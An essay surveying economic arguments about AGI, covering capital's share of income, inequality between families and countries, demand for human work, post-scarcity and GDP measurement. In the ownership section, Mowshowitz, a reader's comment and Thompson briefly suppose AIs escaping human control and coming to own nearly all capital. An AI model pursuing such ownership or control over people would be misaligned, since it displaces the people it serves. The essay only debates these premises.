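After 30 years, the ratio of the thriftier family's wealth to the other's has grown about 4.8-fold. With the same habits and a return of 5%, it would have grown only 1.5-fold. But the other family is also 30 times richer than it was, and it spent more than the thriftier one for the first 26 years. How unequal the families are therefore depends on whether we compare their wealth or their spending. The economist Tom Holden, in a reply reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, thinks we should care about unequal consumption and not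 about unequal wealth.

Differences in returns have the same effect. If both families reinvested 90% but one earned 20% and the other 15%, their wealth would differ by a factor of 3.2 after 30 years. The rich can earn more because some investments have fixed costs, such as investigating a company before buying into it. Trammell and Patel put most weight on firms that stay private, which only founders, early employees and large investors can own directly. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A common explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't assess and that would lose value if the firm described it publicly. Small investors therefore offer less for the shares than large investors who can inspect the firm. As wealth concentrates, firms also have less reason to go public, because the general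 public has less money to invest.

Today, the fortunes of new firms' founders also displace old ones. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end once software replaces entrepreneurs and its owners keep the gains. They concede that AI could also make private firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool, and they describe the outcome as a race between opposing effects. This seems to me the weakest part of their case, since a fund that gave small savers access to private firms would remove much of the difference.

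Who ends up owning most capital would also depend on attitudes to risk. Suppose an investment each year either doubles your money or loses 60% of it, with equal probability. Its average return is 20%, yet someone who puts in all their money each year loses a fifth of it over one good year and one bad year. Someone who puts in a third of their money each year gains about 7% over the same two years. The Kelly rule, a formula for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, prescribes a third here. Trammell and Patel point out that, given equal saving and equal opportunities, people who invest roughly this way end up with nearly all the wealth over a long enough time.

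Inheritance would then determine how much wealth most people start with. Today young people can save from their wages, which are higher because of the capital that older people have built up. If they could no longer build wealth this way, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents have per child and how much of it they pass on. Fortunes now last less long because some heirs squander them, but Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital. Mowshowitz doubts that inheritance would matter much, because he expects people in such a world to stop dying of age and disease.

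All of this would weaken the shocks that keep inequality finite in Piketty's account. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy that retains some of them. Households earn different returns, with a typical spread of about five percentage points, but each household's advantage halves in roughly eight years, and new households with little wealth replace those that die. Without redistribution, the wealth Gini settles at about 0.63, below Trammell and Patel's figure for the United States today. So unequal returns can produce a concentrated but stable distribution, and wealth would concentrate without limit only if advantages lasted for generations.

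### Rich and poor countries

According to Trammell and Patel, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. The poorer countries had plenty of underused labor, and imported equipment and methods quickly made it more productive. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that this source of catch-up growth ends once capital can easily replace labor. A country with a tenth as much capital per person as the United States would then have about a tenth of the income per person. If both countries reinvested at the same rate, they would grow equally fast, and the poorer country's income per person would stay at about a tenth of the US level.

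Investors might still build in poor countries, since robot factories wouldn't need skilled workers nearby. That would raise those countries' GDP, but the profits would go to the foreign owners. Natural resources give another source of income to a few places, such as the Gulf states, whose oil attracts data centers. But these resources bring in only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own a large share of those in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

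Wossnig's simulation suggests that a country could also lose ownership of most of its capital to foreigners. It models a country like the United Kingdom that uses foreign-owned AI and pays license fees worth about an eighth of its output. The AI's owners invest part of the fees in shares of the country's companies, which then pay them dividends as well. They end up with about 70% of the country's capital, or nearly all of it if the fees grow to a quarter of output or more. The size of the fees is an assumption, and competition between AI companies could make them much smaller. But the mechanism could operate in any country that imports its AI, whether rich or poor.

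### Would accumulation stop short?

Albrecht agrees that AI could raise capital's share of income, but he argues that the share need not reach 100%. Savers want perhaps 3 to 5% a year for waiting, plus enough to cover what their machines lose in value. Once the return on a new machine falls below that total, they stop adding to the stock of machines. An elasticity above 1 prevents the return from falling to zero, but it can still fall below what savers require.

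The production function from the first section shows how much this matters. With technology unchanged, the return before depreciation falls toward a floor of

$$R_{\min} = \frac{Y_0}{K_0}\; s_0^{\,\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

where $Y_0/K_0$ is output per unit of capital at the start, $s_0$ is capital's starting share of income, and σ is the elasticity. Suppose capital is worth three years of output and receives 35% of income, and savers require 8%: 3% for waiting and 5% for depreciation.

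| Elasticity | Lowest return on capital | Capital share in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.4% | 42% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 51% |
| 5 | 9.0% | 100% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 11.7% | 100% |

At an elasticity of 2, far above most estimates, capital accumulation stops while labor still receives about half of all income. Albrecht thinks savers would require a return much higher than 8%, because rapid progress makes last year's hardware obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year, savers need a 33% return, which is more than capital earns in the table even when it is a perfect substitute for labor.

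The table assumes that technology stays constant, but AGI would change it. A robot factory that could build a copy of itself in a year would earn an annual return of around 100%, well above Albrecht's threshold. Obsolescence also has an upside, because hardware that loses value to a better model can be replaced more cheaply. Albrecht allows that robots building robots could lower the cost of investment. His argument shows that easy substitution isn't enough for Trammell and Patel's conclusion, which also requires machines that can copy themselves quickly and enough land and energy for them to keep doing so.

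A worker whom a machine can replace perfectly still earns what the machine earns, so labor's share becomes negligible only when there are far more machines than people. Albrecht therefore goes too far in treating perfect substitution as a separate route to a zero labor share, one that works however little capital there is. In a later essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell makes explicit that machines must far outnumber people. He compares the machines' owners to the world's non-Italians, who together earn more than Italians because there are more of them.

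Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) quotes the economist Garett Jones on two cases in which capital's share of income instead goes to zero. In one, people and capital remain strong complements. In the other, AGI replaces people so well that capital becomes "unpriced like air". The post presents both as a thought experiment. Albrecht's reasoning points to a problem with the second case, because investors would stop building machines well before the return on them reached zero.

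### When automation pays for itself

Automation requires investment, and some of the money now comes from workers' savings. If automation cuts wages before it is complete, it could reduce its own funding. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when this risk ends. They define "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of physical capital and "artificial labour" cover the investment that further automation requires. Artificial labour is AI that does human work but that people can own and multiply like capital.

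Suppose that investment is 25% of output, and that owners save 40% of what their machines and AI earn. Breakaway happens when these earnings reach 62.5% of output, because owners' savings then cover all investment. Workers still receive the other 37.5%, and many tasks may still need them, but automation could continue even if they saved nothing.

Edhan and Hellman also find that automation can increase the savings that fund it while making the economy smaller. If output fell from 100 to 98 but the owners' share rose from 62.5% to 66%, their savings would rise from 25 to almost 26. That would be enough to fund the next step of automation, provided it didn't cost more than that increase. But their model assumes that automation keeps advancing, so it doesn't explain why investors would pay for a step that lowers output.

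The effect on workers depends on how easily AI replaces them. In the model, more artificial labor lowers total labor income if the elasticity of substitution between artificial and human labor is above 1/α, where α is physical capital's share of income. If that share is one third, the threshold is 3. Below the threshold, the investment that makes automation independent of workers' savings also raises workers' pay.

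Statistics on the pay of people with jobs could be misleading during such a transition. Edhan and Hellman assume that a job stays with a person until machines can do all of its core tasks. If every job had ten such tasks, scattered at random, people would still hold 40% of jobs when machines could do 95% of tasks, and just under 10% when machines could do 99%. Close to full automation, total labor income and the number of jobs can shrink together, so average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or even rises.

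The paper contains no estimate of how close any economy is to breakaway. It also sorts income by source rather than by person, so savings from a nurse's pension fund count as savings from capital. If most people owned a good deal of stock, a society could reach breakaway and still be fairly equal.

### Whether people would own the machines

Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, and calls it "basic math". He objects to the premises they don't state: that people survive and stay in control, that people rather than AIs own most of the capital, that people can invest sensibly in a world that machines understand better, and that everyone respects property claims of any size forever. He argues that if AIs can own property, they will earn the best returns and end up with all of it. If they can't, he doubts that they could trade and run businesses well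 enough for the property system to work.

A reader's comment under the essay describes how the human share of capital could drift toward zero without any theft. Rapid change keeps creating new forms of capital, index funds are too slow to include them, and AIs recognize the valuable ones sooner than people do. Trammell and Patel apply the same arithmetic of unequal returns to rich and poor families, and in the comment's scenario all of humanity is in the position of the poor family. They give no reason why this arithmetic should apply only between people, so their argument needs some rule or technical arrangement that ensures humans own what AIs earn.

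### Small shares and poverty

Most of the mechanisms in the essay reduce people's shares without making anyone poorer. The family that reinvests 60% still gets rich, even though its share shrinks. Patel objects to the inequality itself. Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth even if others owned galaxies, though he takes seriously the worry that great wealth turns into political power.

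People who own no capital depend on wages and transfers for their income. The wage models in the previous section range from large gains to a collapse, and how concentrated wealth is doesn't determine which of them is right. If wages did collapse, people without capital would need public or private support to live. The cost could be small relative to the economy. If output per person rose a hundredfold, 1% of it would be enough to pay everyone today's average income.

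People who do own capital could lose it permanently. Today, someone who loses their savings can rebuild them by working. If wages were too low to save from, a single bad investment or a few years of overspending could leave a family and its descendants with no way to recover. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that, if governments don't redistribute in other ways, they might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital.

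## Models of demand: whether people would keep paying for human work

Whether people could live on their wages after AGI also depends on what buyers want. Human-intrinsic goods, such as live music, would still need people however good machines became. Human work would stay scarce even as machines multiplied, because each person has only their own time to sell. The strongest argument for a high labor share is that people might spend most of their money on this work once everything else is plentiful.

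Trammell doubts this conclusion but gives the clearest version of the argument. In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, people's wellbeing depends on machine-made goods *K* and human work *L*:

$$u(K,L) = 10\,(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

These people care fairly little about human work. It can add at most 1 to their wellbeing, while machine-made goods can add 10. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to what one more unit adds to wellbeing, which is $10e^{-K}$ for machine-made goods and $e^{-L}$ for human work. Multiplying prices by quantities gives labor's share of spending:

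$$\text{labor share} = \frac{L\,e^{-L}}{10K\,e^{-K} + L\,e^{-L}}$$

Now hold *L* at 1 and let machine-made goods multiply:

| Machine-made goods, *K* | Labor share | Price of a unit of human work, in machine-made goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 810 |

The last price applies only to very small trades, since there are only 10 machine-made units per person. Once *K* passes 1, the price of machine-made goods falls proportionally faster than their quantity grows, so total spending on them shrinks. At *K* = 10, people devote 99% of their spending to human work, which provides about 6% of their wellbeing.

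Human work is also a luxury in this example. If there are five machine-made units per person and nearly everyone has the same budget, someone with less than 38% of that budget buys no human work, while someone extremely rich spends about five sixths of their money on it.

Standard growth models rule out by assumption a future in which labor keeps a high share of income because people keep paying for human work. They have a single good, which people can either consume or turn into capital at a fixed rate. Labor then keeps a high share only if a lack of workers holds back the production of machines as well as consumer goods, but few buyers care whether a person built a machine. Trammell suggests modeling the two kinds of production separately. One robot can then become many robots by next year while the number of ballerinas stays the same, so robots get cheaper relative to ballet. Economists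 also usually assume that people divide their budgets in the same proportions however rich they are, which excludes luxuries.

### The relational sector

How much this matters depends on how many goods are like live music. Americans spend only 1.1% of GDP on arts, entertainment and recreation, and pay in that industry is under 0.6% of GDP. In *What will be scarce?*, an April 2026 essay, Imas describes a much larger "relational sector" that covers all goods and services whose value depends partly on the person providing them, including teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. He says these more relational fields employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

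Machines could still take over much of the work in these jobs. Imas told Patel that a doctor spends a lot of time on insurance documents and calls to drug companies. If patients would pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis, he would count the job as relational even if machines did everything else. But no one knows how much of a nurse's current pay is for being human, because there is no machine nurse to compare with. The 50 million jobs therefore show how large the sector might be, rather than how much people would pay to keep humans in it. (Some of these jobs overlap with Restrepo's supplementary work, but the cost of a machine replacement doesn't limit pay if the buyer insists on a person.)

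Imas expects spending to shift toward this sector as people get richer. He cites Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who estimated in 2021 that rising incomes explain over 75% of past shifts in spending and employment between farming, manufacturing and services. In a 2022 US survey, the highest-earning fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the lowest-earning fifth, and the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

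He also argues that people don't tire of exclusive goods, because their appeal is having what others lack. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2024) found that people offered more for a good when the experimenters barred more of the other participants from getting it. Offers roughly doubled in some experiments, even though buyers were anonymous and those excluded were chosen at random.

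Imas expects the labor share to remain substantial in rich countries, though he doesn't claim it will rise or even hold steady. He is more worried about poorer countries that make commodities for rich ones.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson is more confident that there will be work for everyone. In *AI and the Human Condition*, his January 2026 reply to Trammell and Patel in Stratechery, he gives three reasons to be skeptical of their argument. He argues first that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything they need. Second, like Mowshowitz, he doubts that such capable machines would stay under human control and subject to today's property laws. Third, he argues that people have always found new jobs, even as the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to 1% two centuries later. But displaced farmworkers moved into jobs that machines couldn't yet do,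 so this history doesn't show what would happen once machines could do every job.

Thompson argues that "humans want humans". He expects people to keep preferring human lovers, and to impress them with unique, imperfect human-made things rather than flawless robot-made ones. He also expects plentiful AI art to make human art more valuable. He says Trammell and Patel assume that envy will survive abundance, so they should allow the desire for other people to survive it too. That is a reasonable point about human nature, but the labor share depends on how much people would pay for human work, and they can want each other's company without paying for it.

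### What people pay in experiments

In surveys, most people say they would pay more for human-made work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said this about creative work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people gave paintings, music and news headlines lower ratings when they believed AI had made them. In one experiment, participants did this even though they said they couldn't tell AI-made works from human-made ones.

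The preference for human work is much harder to find when people spend their own money. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the beginning of a story that GPT-4 had written. Half believed it was by a published author, and the other half knew it was by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower. But when asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, the two groups made average offers that differed by only 0.2 cents. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but the label made no significant difference even to their offers.

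Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a computer-game market with 1,025 participants. People working with an AI coding agent designed some of the games, and an AI working on its own designed others. In the first study, players offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Across the pooled studies, players offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. That difference could easily be due to chance. Telling players that their money would go to the human designer had no effect either.

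*When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) describes research with similar findings from a popular online image marketplace, where the arrival of AI-generated images raised sales but crowded out human creators.

There is less evidence about services, which make up most of the relational sector. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 participants in which people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT and others with a human, and everyone knew which kind of adviser they had. They preferred the AI's advice, although neither kind changed how much they gave. The human advisers were other participants, so the result may not apply to a trusted doctor or teacher.

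People do seem to pay extra for human-made art prints. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for physical prints and found that being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print, but only 21% to the value of an AI-made one. (In the interview with Patel, Imas instead says the number of copies made no difference for the AI print.) These results can be consistent with the story and game experiments. Only one person can own a physical print, while stories and games are easy to copy. And if any AI involvement makes a product less special, as Imas and Mandel suggest, Conlon and Schwardmann's human-designed games were already less special because an AI had written the code.

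The premium for human work can also depend on what people compare it with. In research that Columbia Business School describes, people valued human-made art more highly when they compared it with AI art, but not when AI wasn't mentioned.

All these experiments are limited evidence about the distant future. The stakes in the story and game experiments were small, and readers made their offers after reading half the story. Conlon and Schwardmann say their results may not extend to superstar markets such as music and books, and that buyers might care more if they knew the producer.

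A more basic problem is that the experiments measure what people will pay at today's incomes. In Trammell's example, a unit of human work adds the same amount to wellbeing whether its price is 0.1 or 810 machine-made units. Its price rises because, as people get richer, they care less about the goods they give up for it. A tiny premium for human work today could therefore be compatible with a labor share near 100% later, but no premium would not be. A tiny premium is hard to distinguish from none in a small experiment. Abel and Johnson, for example, can rule out only effects larger than 0.18 standard deviations.

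### Why the labor share could fall anyway

Trammell thinks human-intrinsic goods will probably slow the fall in the labor share without reversing it. One reason is that people could spend their money on other scarce things instead. His Forethought essay lists natural resources, beaches, historical artifacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, goods with a monopoly seller, and inventions too new for mass production. Mining alone accounts for 1.2% of US GDP, more than twice the pay in arts and entertainment.

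Contests could also absorb a lot of spending, because what matters in a contest is having more than your rivals. Trammell's examples include weapons, cybersecurity, legal services, marketing and beauty products. In the simplest case, doubling the total supply halves the price, so the share of income people spend on the contest doesn't change. That share could rise if the biggest spender almost always won, as might happen in a war, or fall if extra spending eventually stopped mattering, as in a lawsuit where the evidence decides the outcome. Competition for status could favor human work, such as a large staff of servants, but rich people also compete by owning sports teams and rocket companies, or by being the richest.

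Some people might always want more of what machines can provide, such as extra years of life. A utilitarian might want to create as many happy artificial minds as possible, if such minds can exist. A few people like this could be enough to push the capital share toward 100%, since the heaviest savers would end up with most of the wealth. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could take his wealth out of Meta and spend it, but prefers to let Meta build more data centers. Imas replied that rich people usually accumulate wealth to win admiration and then spend it, on libraries for instance. He had no reply to the possibility that a few exceptions would be enough to push the capital share that high.

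Enjoying human work also takes time. To show how this could reduce demand, Trammell changes the function to

$$u = (1-L)\,N\,(1-e^{-K}) + L$$

where *L* is now the fraction of people's time that they spend on human-made goods, and *N* is the quality of what machines offer. Once $N(1-e^{-K})$ exceeds 1, people are better off spending no time on human-made goods, even if those goods are free. With *N* = 2, this happens when *K* reaches about 0.7. Similarly, someone who prefers a driverless taxi wouldn't take one with a driver even at no charge. Appetite, physical stamina and space at home are limited in the same way. This objection is stronger for a night at the theater than for Imas's doctor, since a patient gives up very little by hearing the machine's diagnosis from a person.

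Trammell also expects people to keep inventing new things for machines to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly all their money on singers. But people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive almost none of total spending. To allow for new goods, he writes the function as

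$$u = N\,(1-e^{-K/N}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

where *N* now rises as the range of machine-made goods expands. With *K* and *N* both at 10 and *L* at 1, the labor share is again 9%. If *K* then grows tenfold, to 100, the result depends on how much *N* grows:

| Range of goods, *N* | Labor share when *K* = 100 |
|---|---|
| 10 (no new goods) | 99% |
| 30 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

The labor share stays about the same if *N* triples while capital grows tenfold. If capital then grows tenfold again, *N* would have to grow almost sixfold to hold the share at 9%. For the labor share to fall forever in this example, invention has to proceed nearly as fast as capital grows. Even in the bottom row, though, workers aren't poorer, because a unit of human work buys as many machine-made goods as at the start, from a wider range.

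Richer households in the United States spend a larger part of their budgets on labor-intensive goods, which would tend to raise labor's share of income as the country grows richer. Joachim Hubmer's research suggests that the labor share has fallen in recent decades because new technology made capital more useful fast enough to outweigh this effect.

Imas accepts that both forces exist but disagrees about which will be stronger. He thinks people gave up handmade goods because machine-made ones were much cheaper and most households had little money, and that they might return to human-made goods once the machine-made versions cost almost nothing. Trammell commented under the essay that people are now hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on performers. He therefore doubts that today's billionaires show how everyone will spend, since later inventions may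 attract the money instead. Human work has done much better historically if we count care and teaching as well as performance, but buyers of those services had no machine that could do the whole job.

### Who would receive the pay

A high labor share could still leave most workers with little of the total. Trammell notes that the share might stay up only because of a few stars, such as top entertainers, while everyone else's pay shrank relative to GDP. This is most likely for work that one person can deliver to millions of people at once, such as podcasting, which Thompson gives as an example of work where the human element is essential. A huge audience needs very few podcasters. A nurse or a teacher can help only a limited number of people, so spending on care and education would go to many more workers.

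Demand for human work would also depend on how income is distributed. If a small group of owners received most of the income, they would be the main customers for human work, but they would have only so many hours in which to be taught, nursed or entertained. They might bid up the pay of the people they liked best without employing many others. For most people to earn a living from human-intrinsic work, many people would need enough income to buy it.

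## Post-scarcity: what abundance would and would not end

People would need little income, from work or any other source, if the things they buy became cheap enough. The hope that growth could bring this about is much older than AI, and its best-known version dates from the Great Depression.

### Keynes's two forecasts

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted that in a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. That takes growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. If there were no important wars and no large rise in population, he thought, the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly over by 2030. He also suggested a fifteen-hour working week. People would need to work less than that, but he thought most would be unhappy with nothing to do, so they would share out the remaining work.

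The first forecast came true early. According to *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021), real GDP per person in the United Kingdom was 5.15 times as high in 2011 as in 1931, despite a world war and slower growth than in most other advanced economies. The second forecast, a fifteen-hour week, was far off. That would be 780 hours a year, but British men worked about 2,500 hours in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011.

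Some of the missing leisure came in retirement. A 20-year-old man could expect under five years of retirement in 1931 and over sixteen in 2011. His expected lifetime hours of leisure and housework together rose by 58%. Crafts estimates that Keynes would have predicted 53%, given how long experts then expected people to live. Leisure alone rose by only 42%, because men took on more housework. Longer retirements also help explain long working hours, since people have to save for them.

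Even so, people took most of the gains as consumption, which rose 4.7-fold per person. Keynes had allowed for this possibility. He distinguished absolute needs, which we feel regardless of what other people have, from relative needs, which we satisfy only by rising above others. He conceded that relative needs might be insatiable.

A fivefold rise in income therefore didn't bring people close to having enough. It is a weaker guide to how much they would work after AGI, because twentieth-century workers could earn more by working more. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that people could still want more money even if nobody had a reason to hire them.

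### Three meanings of post-scarcity

People now use "post-scarcity" for at least three different conditions: necessities cost almost nothing, people can have most of what they want, or nothing has a price. Elon Musk has promised something like each of them. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he called for a "universal HIGH INCOME", paid through federal checks, to deal with unemployment caused by AI. Fortune quotes him promising a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income". In June, just before becoming the first trillionaire, he said that money "will stop being relevant" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’*). Musk credits Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which are set in a society without money.

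These promises don't fit together very well. A government check is useful only if things have prices, and an income is high only if some people could have a lower one.

Musk argues that robots will produce goods faster than the money supply grows, so prices will fall until nobody needs money. But falling prices make each dollar more useful. If output grew a hundredfold while total spending in dollars stayed the same, prices would fall by 99% on average. A $30,000 car whose price fell that much would cost $300, and a buyer would still need the $300. Musk also says that the same growth in output would keep the checks he proposes from causing inflation. Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, calls this possible but "wishful thinking". The extra output could easily keep car prices down while the price of beachfront land still rose.

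Other company leaders have been less definite. In a July 2026 post (quoted in Reece, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked what economic models would "help everyone thrive in a post-scarcity world". He thus treats the division of the gains as a problem that abundance would leave unsolved. Sam Altman of OpenAI said at one event that he wants to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", an old phrase from the energy industry that he admits "didn't quite work" in that industry. Gizmodo noted that he also predicted at the event that people would buy intelligence from OpenAI "on a meter".

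Korinek objects to the term "post-scarcity" and prefers "material abundance". Economists call a resource scarce if its price is above zero, and resources would still have prices after AGI, however low. He adds that people in 1800 would have found it inconceivable that their descendants would be twenty times richer. They might have called our world post-scarcity, yet people today still have to compare prices with their incomes.

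A good can be free to use even though it costs money to produce. A household with unlimited broadband pays nothing extra to stream one more film, but it pays a monthly fee, and the broadband company pays for cables and electricity. If nothing had a price, there would still be only one of a particular house by the sea, and people would need some other way to decide who got it, such as a queue, a lottery or an official's decision.

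### How far prices could fall

Automation removes the cost of human work from a product's price. What remains is the cost of energy, materials, land and machine time. Suppose one person's groceries cost $100 a week, and that $65 of this pays for work at every stage from the farm to the shop. The other figures here are equally invented, with materials left out for simplicity:

| | Human work | Machine time | Energy | Land | Total |
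|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $65 | $15 | $10 | $10 | $100 |
| Machines do all the work | $0 | $25 | $10 | $10 | $45 |
| Machine time also gets ten times cheaper | $0 | $2.50 | $10 | $10 | $22.50 |
| Energy and land then get five times dearer | $0 | $2.50 | $50 | $50 | $102.50 |

Full automation cuts the bill by more than half, and cheaper machines then halve what remains. After that, even free machines would save only another $2.50. Further savings have to come from cheaper energy and land, or from growing food with less of both. In the last row, the economy is booming, and its owners bid up the prices of energy and land because they want them for other purposes. The groceries then cost slightly more than they did at the start, although nobody earns a wage producing them.

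The outcome in the last row isn't inevitable. AGI could make solar power much cheaper, for example, or food could come from factories that need little land. Machine time also might not get so cheap, because a machine's time costs whatever it could earn elsewhere, as in Restrepo's model.

Korinek adds that lower prices leave workers better off only if prices fall faster than wages. Food takes a lot of energy to produce, and he thinks wages are likely to fall faster than energy prices. Someone whose pay fell from $1,000 a week to $20 couldn't afford the groceries even at $22.50.

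### What GDP would miss

According to *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Altman has predicted that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world". GDP in current dollars could fall this way, but real GDP, which is adjusted for price changes, should rise with production. However, that adjustment works badly when a nearly free product replaces an expensive one.

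Suppose a patient sees a doctor five times a year at $100 a visit. An equally good AI then becomes available at ten cents a consultation, and the patient uses it 200 times a year. Annual spending on medical advice drops from $500 to $20. Replacing the five visits would take only 50 cents, so the patient gains $499.50 a year, plus whatever the other 195 consultations are worth beyond their price. If statisticians treat the AI as a cheaper version of the same service, they record a huge fall in price and a rise in real GDP. If they treat it as a new product, they record no fall in price, and because the patient spends the $480 saved on something else, real consumption appears unchanged.

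Products that are free from the start are even harder to count, because GDP values goods at market prices. In a 2019 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various online services. The median answer was about $17,500 for a year without search engines. Such answers are hypothetical and can't simply be added up across products, but they suggest that the price of a free service is a poor guide to its value.

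Measured income doesn't fully show who captures the gains, because it leaves out some of the value that users get from free goods. If owners received 95% of measured income but everyone had free access to the same medical care, tutoring and entertainment, living standards would be less unequal than incomes. How much less would depend on which goods became free, since free entertainment would do little to help people pay rent.

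GDP can also overstate welfare. If two countries each double their spending on weapons, both GDPs can rise while neither country becomes safer.

### Whether people would mind the gaps

Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the world's longest yacht. If one has a 200-meter yacht and the other builds one of 210 meters, the first has to build a longer one, and no amount of growth can satisfy both. Economists call such goods positional, because their value depends on how they compare with what others have. Imas and Madarász's experiments on exclusion suggest that people who aren't billionaires want them too.

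Researchers disagree about how much people's happiness depends on comparing their income with others'. Richard Easterlin reported in 1974 that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole hadn't become clearly happier as the country grew richer. One explanation is that people judge their income against other people's. With more data, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in 2008 that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and they found no income level at which this effect stopped. They concluded that absolute income clearly mattered and that comparison had a more limited role. But Erzo Luttmer found in 2005 that Americans reported being less happy when their neighbors earned more, and that the difference was about as large as if their own income had fallen by a similar amount.

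A simple formula shows what is at stake:

$$\text{well-being} = \ln(\text{own income}) - b\,\ln(\text{others' average income})$$

Here *b* measures how much people mind what others have. If *b* is 0 they don't care, and if it is 1 only their relative position matters. In the first section's example, output per person rises a hundredfold and the poorer half become ten times richer. Their well-being changes by (1 − 2*b*) × ln 10, so they feel worse off if *b* is above one half. But if they compare themselves only with neighbors who have also become ten times richer, the change is (1 − *b*) × ln 10, and they gain whenever *b* is below 1.

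So it matters whom people compare themselves with. Luttmer's result concerns neighbors, and people might not be as bothered by owners of robot factories whom they never meet. None of these studies covers a society in which the poor have everything they need and can't improve their position by working. They might care less about their rank, since it would no longer reflect on them, or resent it more, since they couldn't change it.

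### Life without work

Keynes worried more about boredom than envy. He expected something like a general "nervous breakdown" when people lost the need to work, and thought the idle rich of his day had mostly failed to find anything better to do. The growth of retirement gives some reason to doubt this. In UK surveys from 2011 to 2015, which Crafts cites, average life satisfaction was about 7.8 out of 10 at ages 65 and 70, higher than at any age between 20 and 65. But retired people differ from the young in other ways, and many feel they have earned their rest.

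In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) goes further and imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and thinks people could cope with it by developing a culture of hobbies, art, sport and conversation. "Deep redundancy" would affect the hobbies too. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their muscles during sleep, or to study if a machine could write knowledge directly into their brain.

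Bostrom's main answer is artificial purpose. People in a solved world could set themselves goals that ruled out help from machines, much as golfers have to use a club even though they could carry the ball to the hole by hand. People's lives in such a world could also contain far more pleasure and beauty than ours. Some philosophers think a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which would be impossible if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough for a meaningful life. Hammerton objects that the book never works out how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

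In his book, Bostrom assumes that people have already dealt with the technical and political problems of advanced AI. He asks how to live well with the gains, a question that arises only for people who have received some of them.

### Someone with no income

A person with no income can't buy groceries, whether they cost $100 a week or $22.50. To benefit from abundance, they would need to own something that earns money, receive money or goods from someone else, or find a supplier that charges nothing. Keynes's answer was to share out the remaining work, which would also share out the wages, but under full automation there might be no wages to share.

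One optimistic reply is that almost everybody would still have an income. Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, expects no mass unemployment, because many jobs still require humans and comparative advantage keeps people in work. He thinks AI will eventually increase leisure, though for now he is working harder because of it. His forecast mostly covers a long period of rebuilding institutions around AI, so it gives little reassurance about an economy in which machines can do every job for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

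A better reply is that abundance would make it cheap to provide for everyone. Feeding eight billion people at $22.50 each a week would cost about $9.4 trillion a year, which is less than 0.1% of world output if output were a hundred times what it is today. Even at $102.50 each a week, the cost would be about 0.4%. People could receive the money as a transfer or as income from a small stake in capital for everyone. The stake is closer to the "collective ownership" that Altman now prefers to a basic income.

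But somebody has to provide the money. The economist Ioana Marinescu, quoted by Rogelberg, worries that the people who gain from AI will later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. She adds that nobody yet knows who the winners will be, which is a reason to settle the terms early, while most people can still imagine needing the help.

The end of money wouldn't remove this difficulty. When the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked Musk about his trillion dollars, Musk replied that it was only "some percentage ownership in companies that I built". If those companies owned the robots, his stake would still give him a say in what the robots made and who received it, even if nobody used dollars.

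## Political arguments: whether property rights, taxes and transfers would hold

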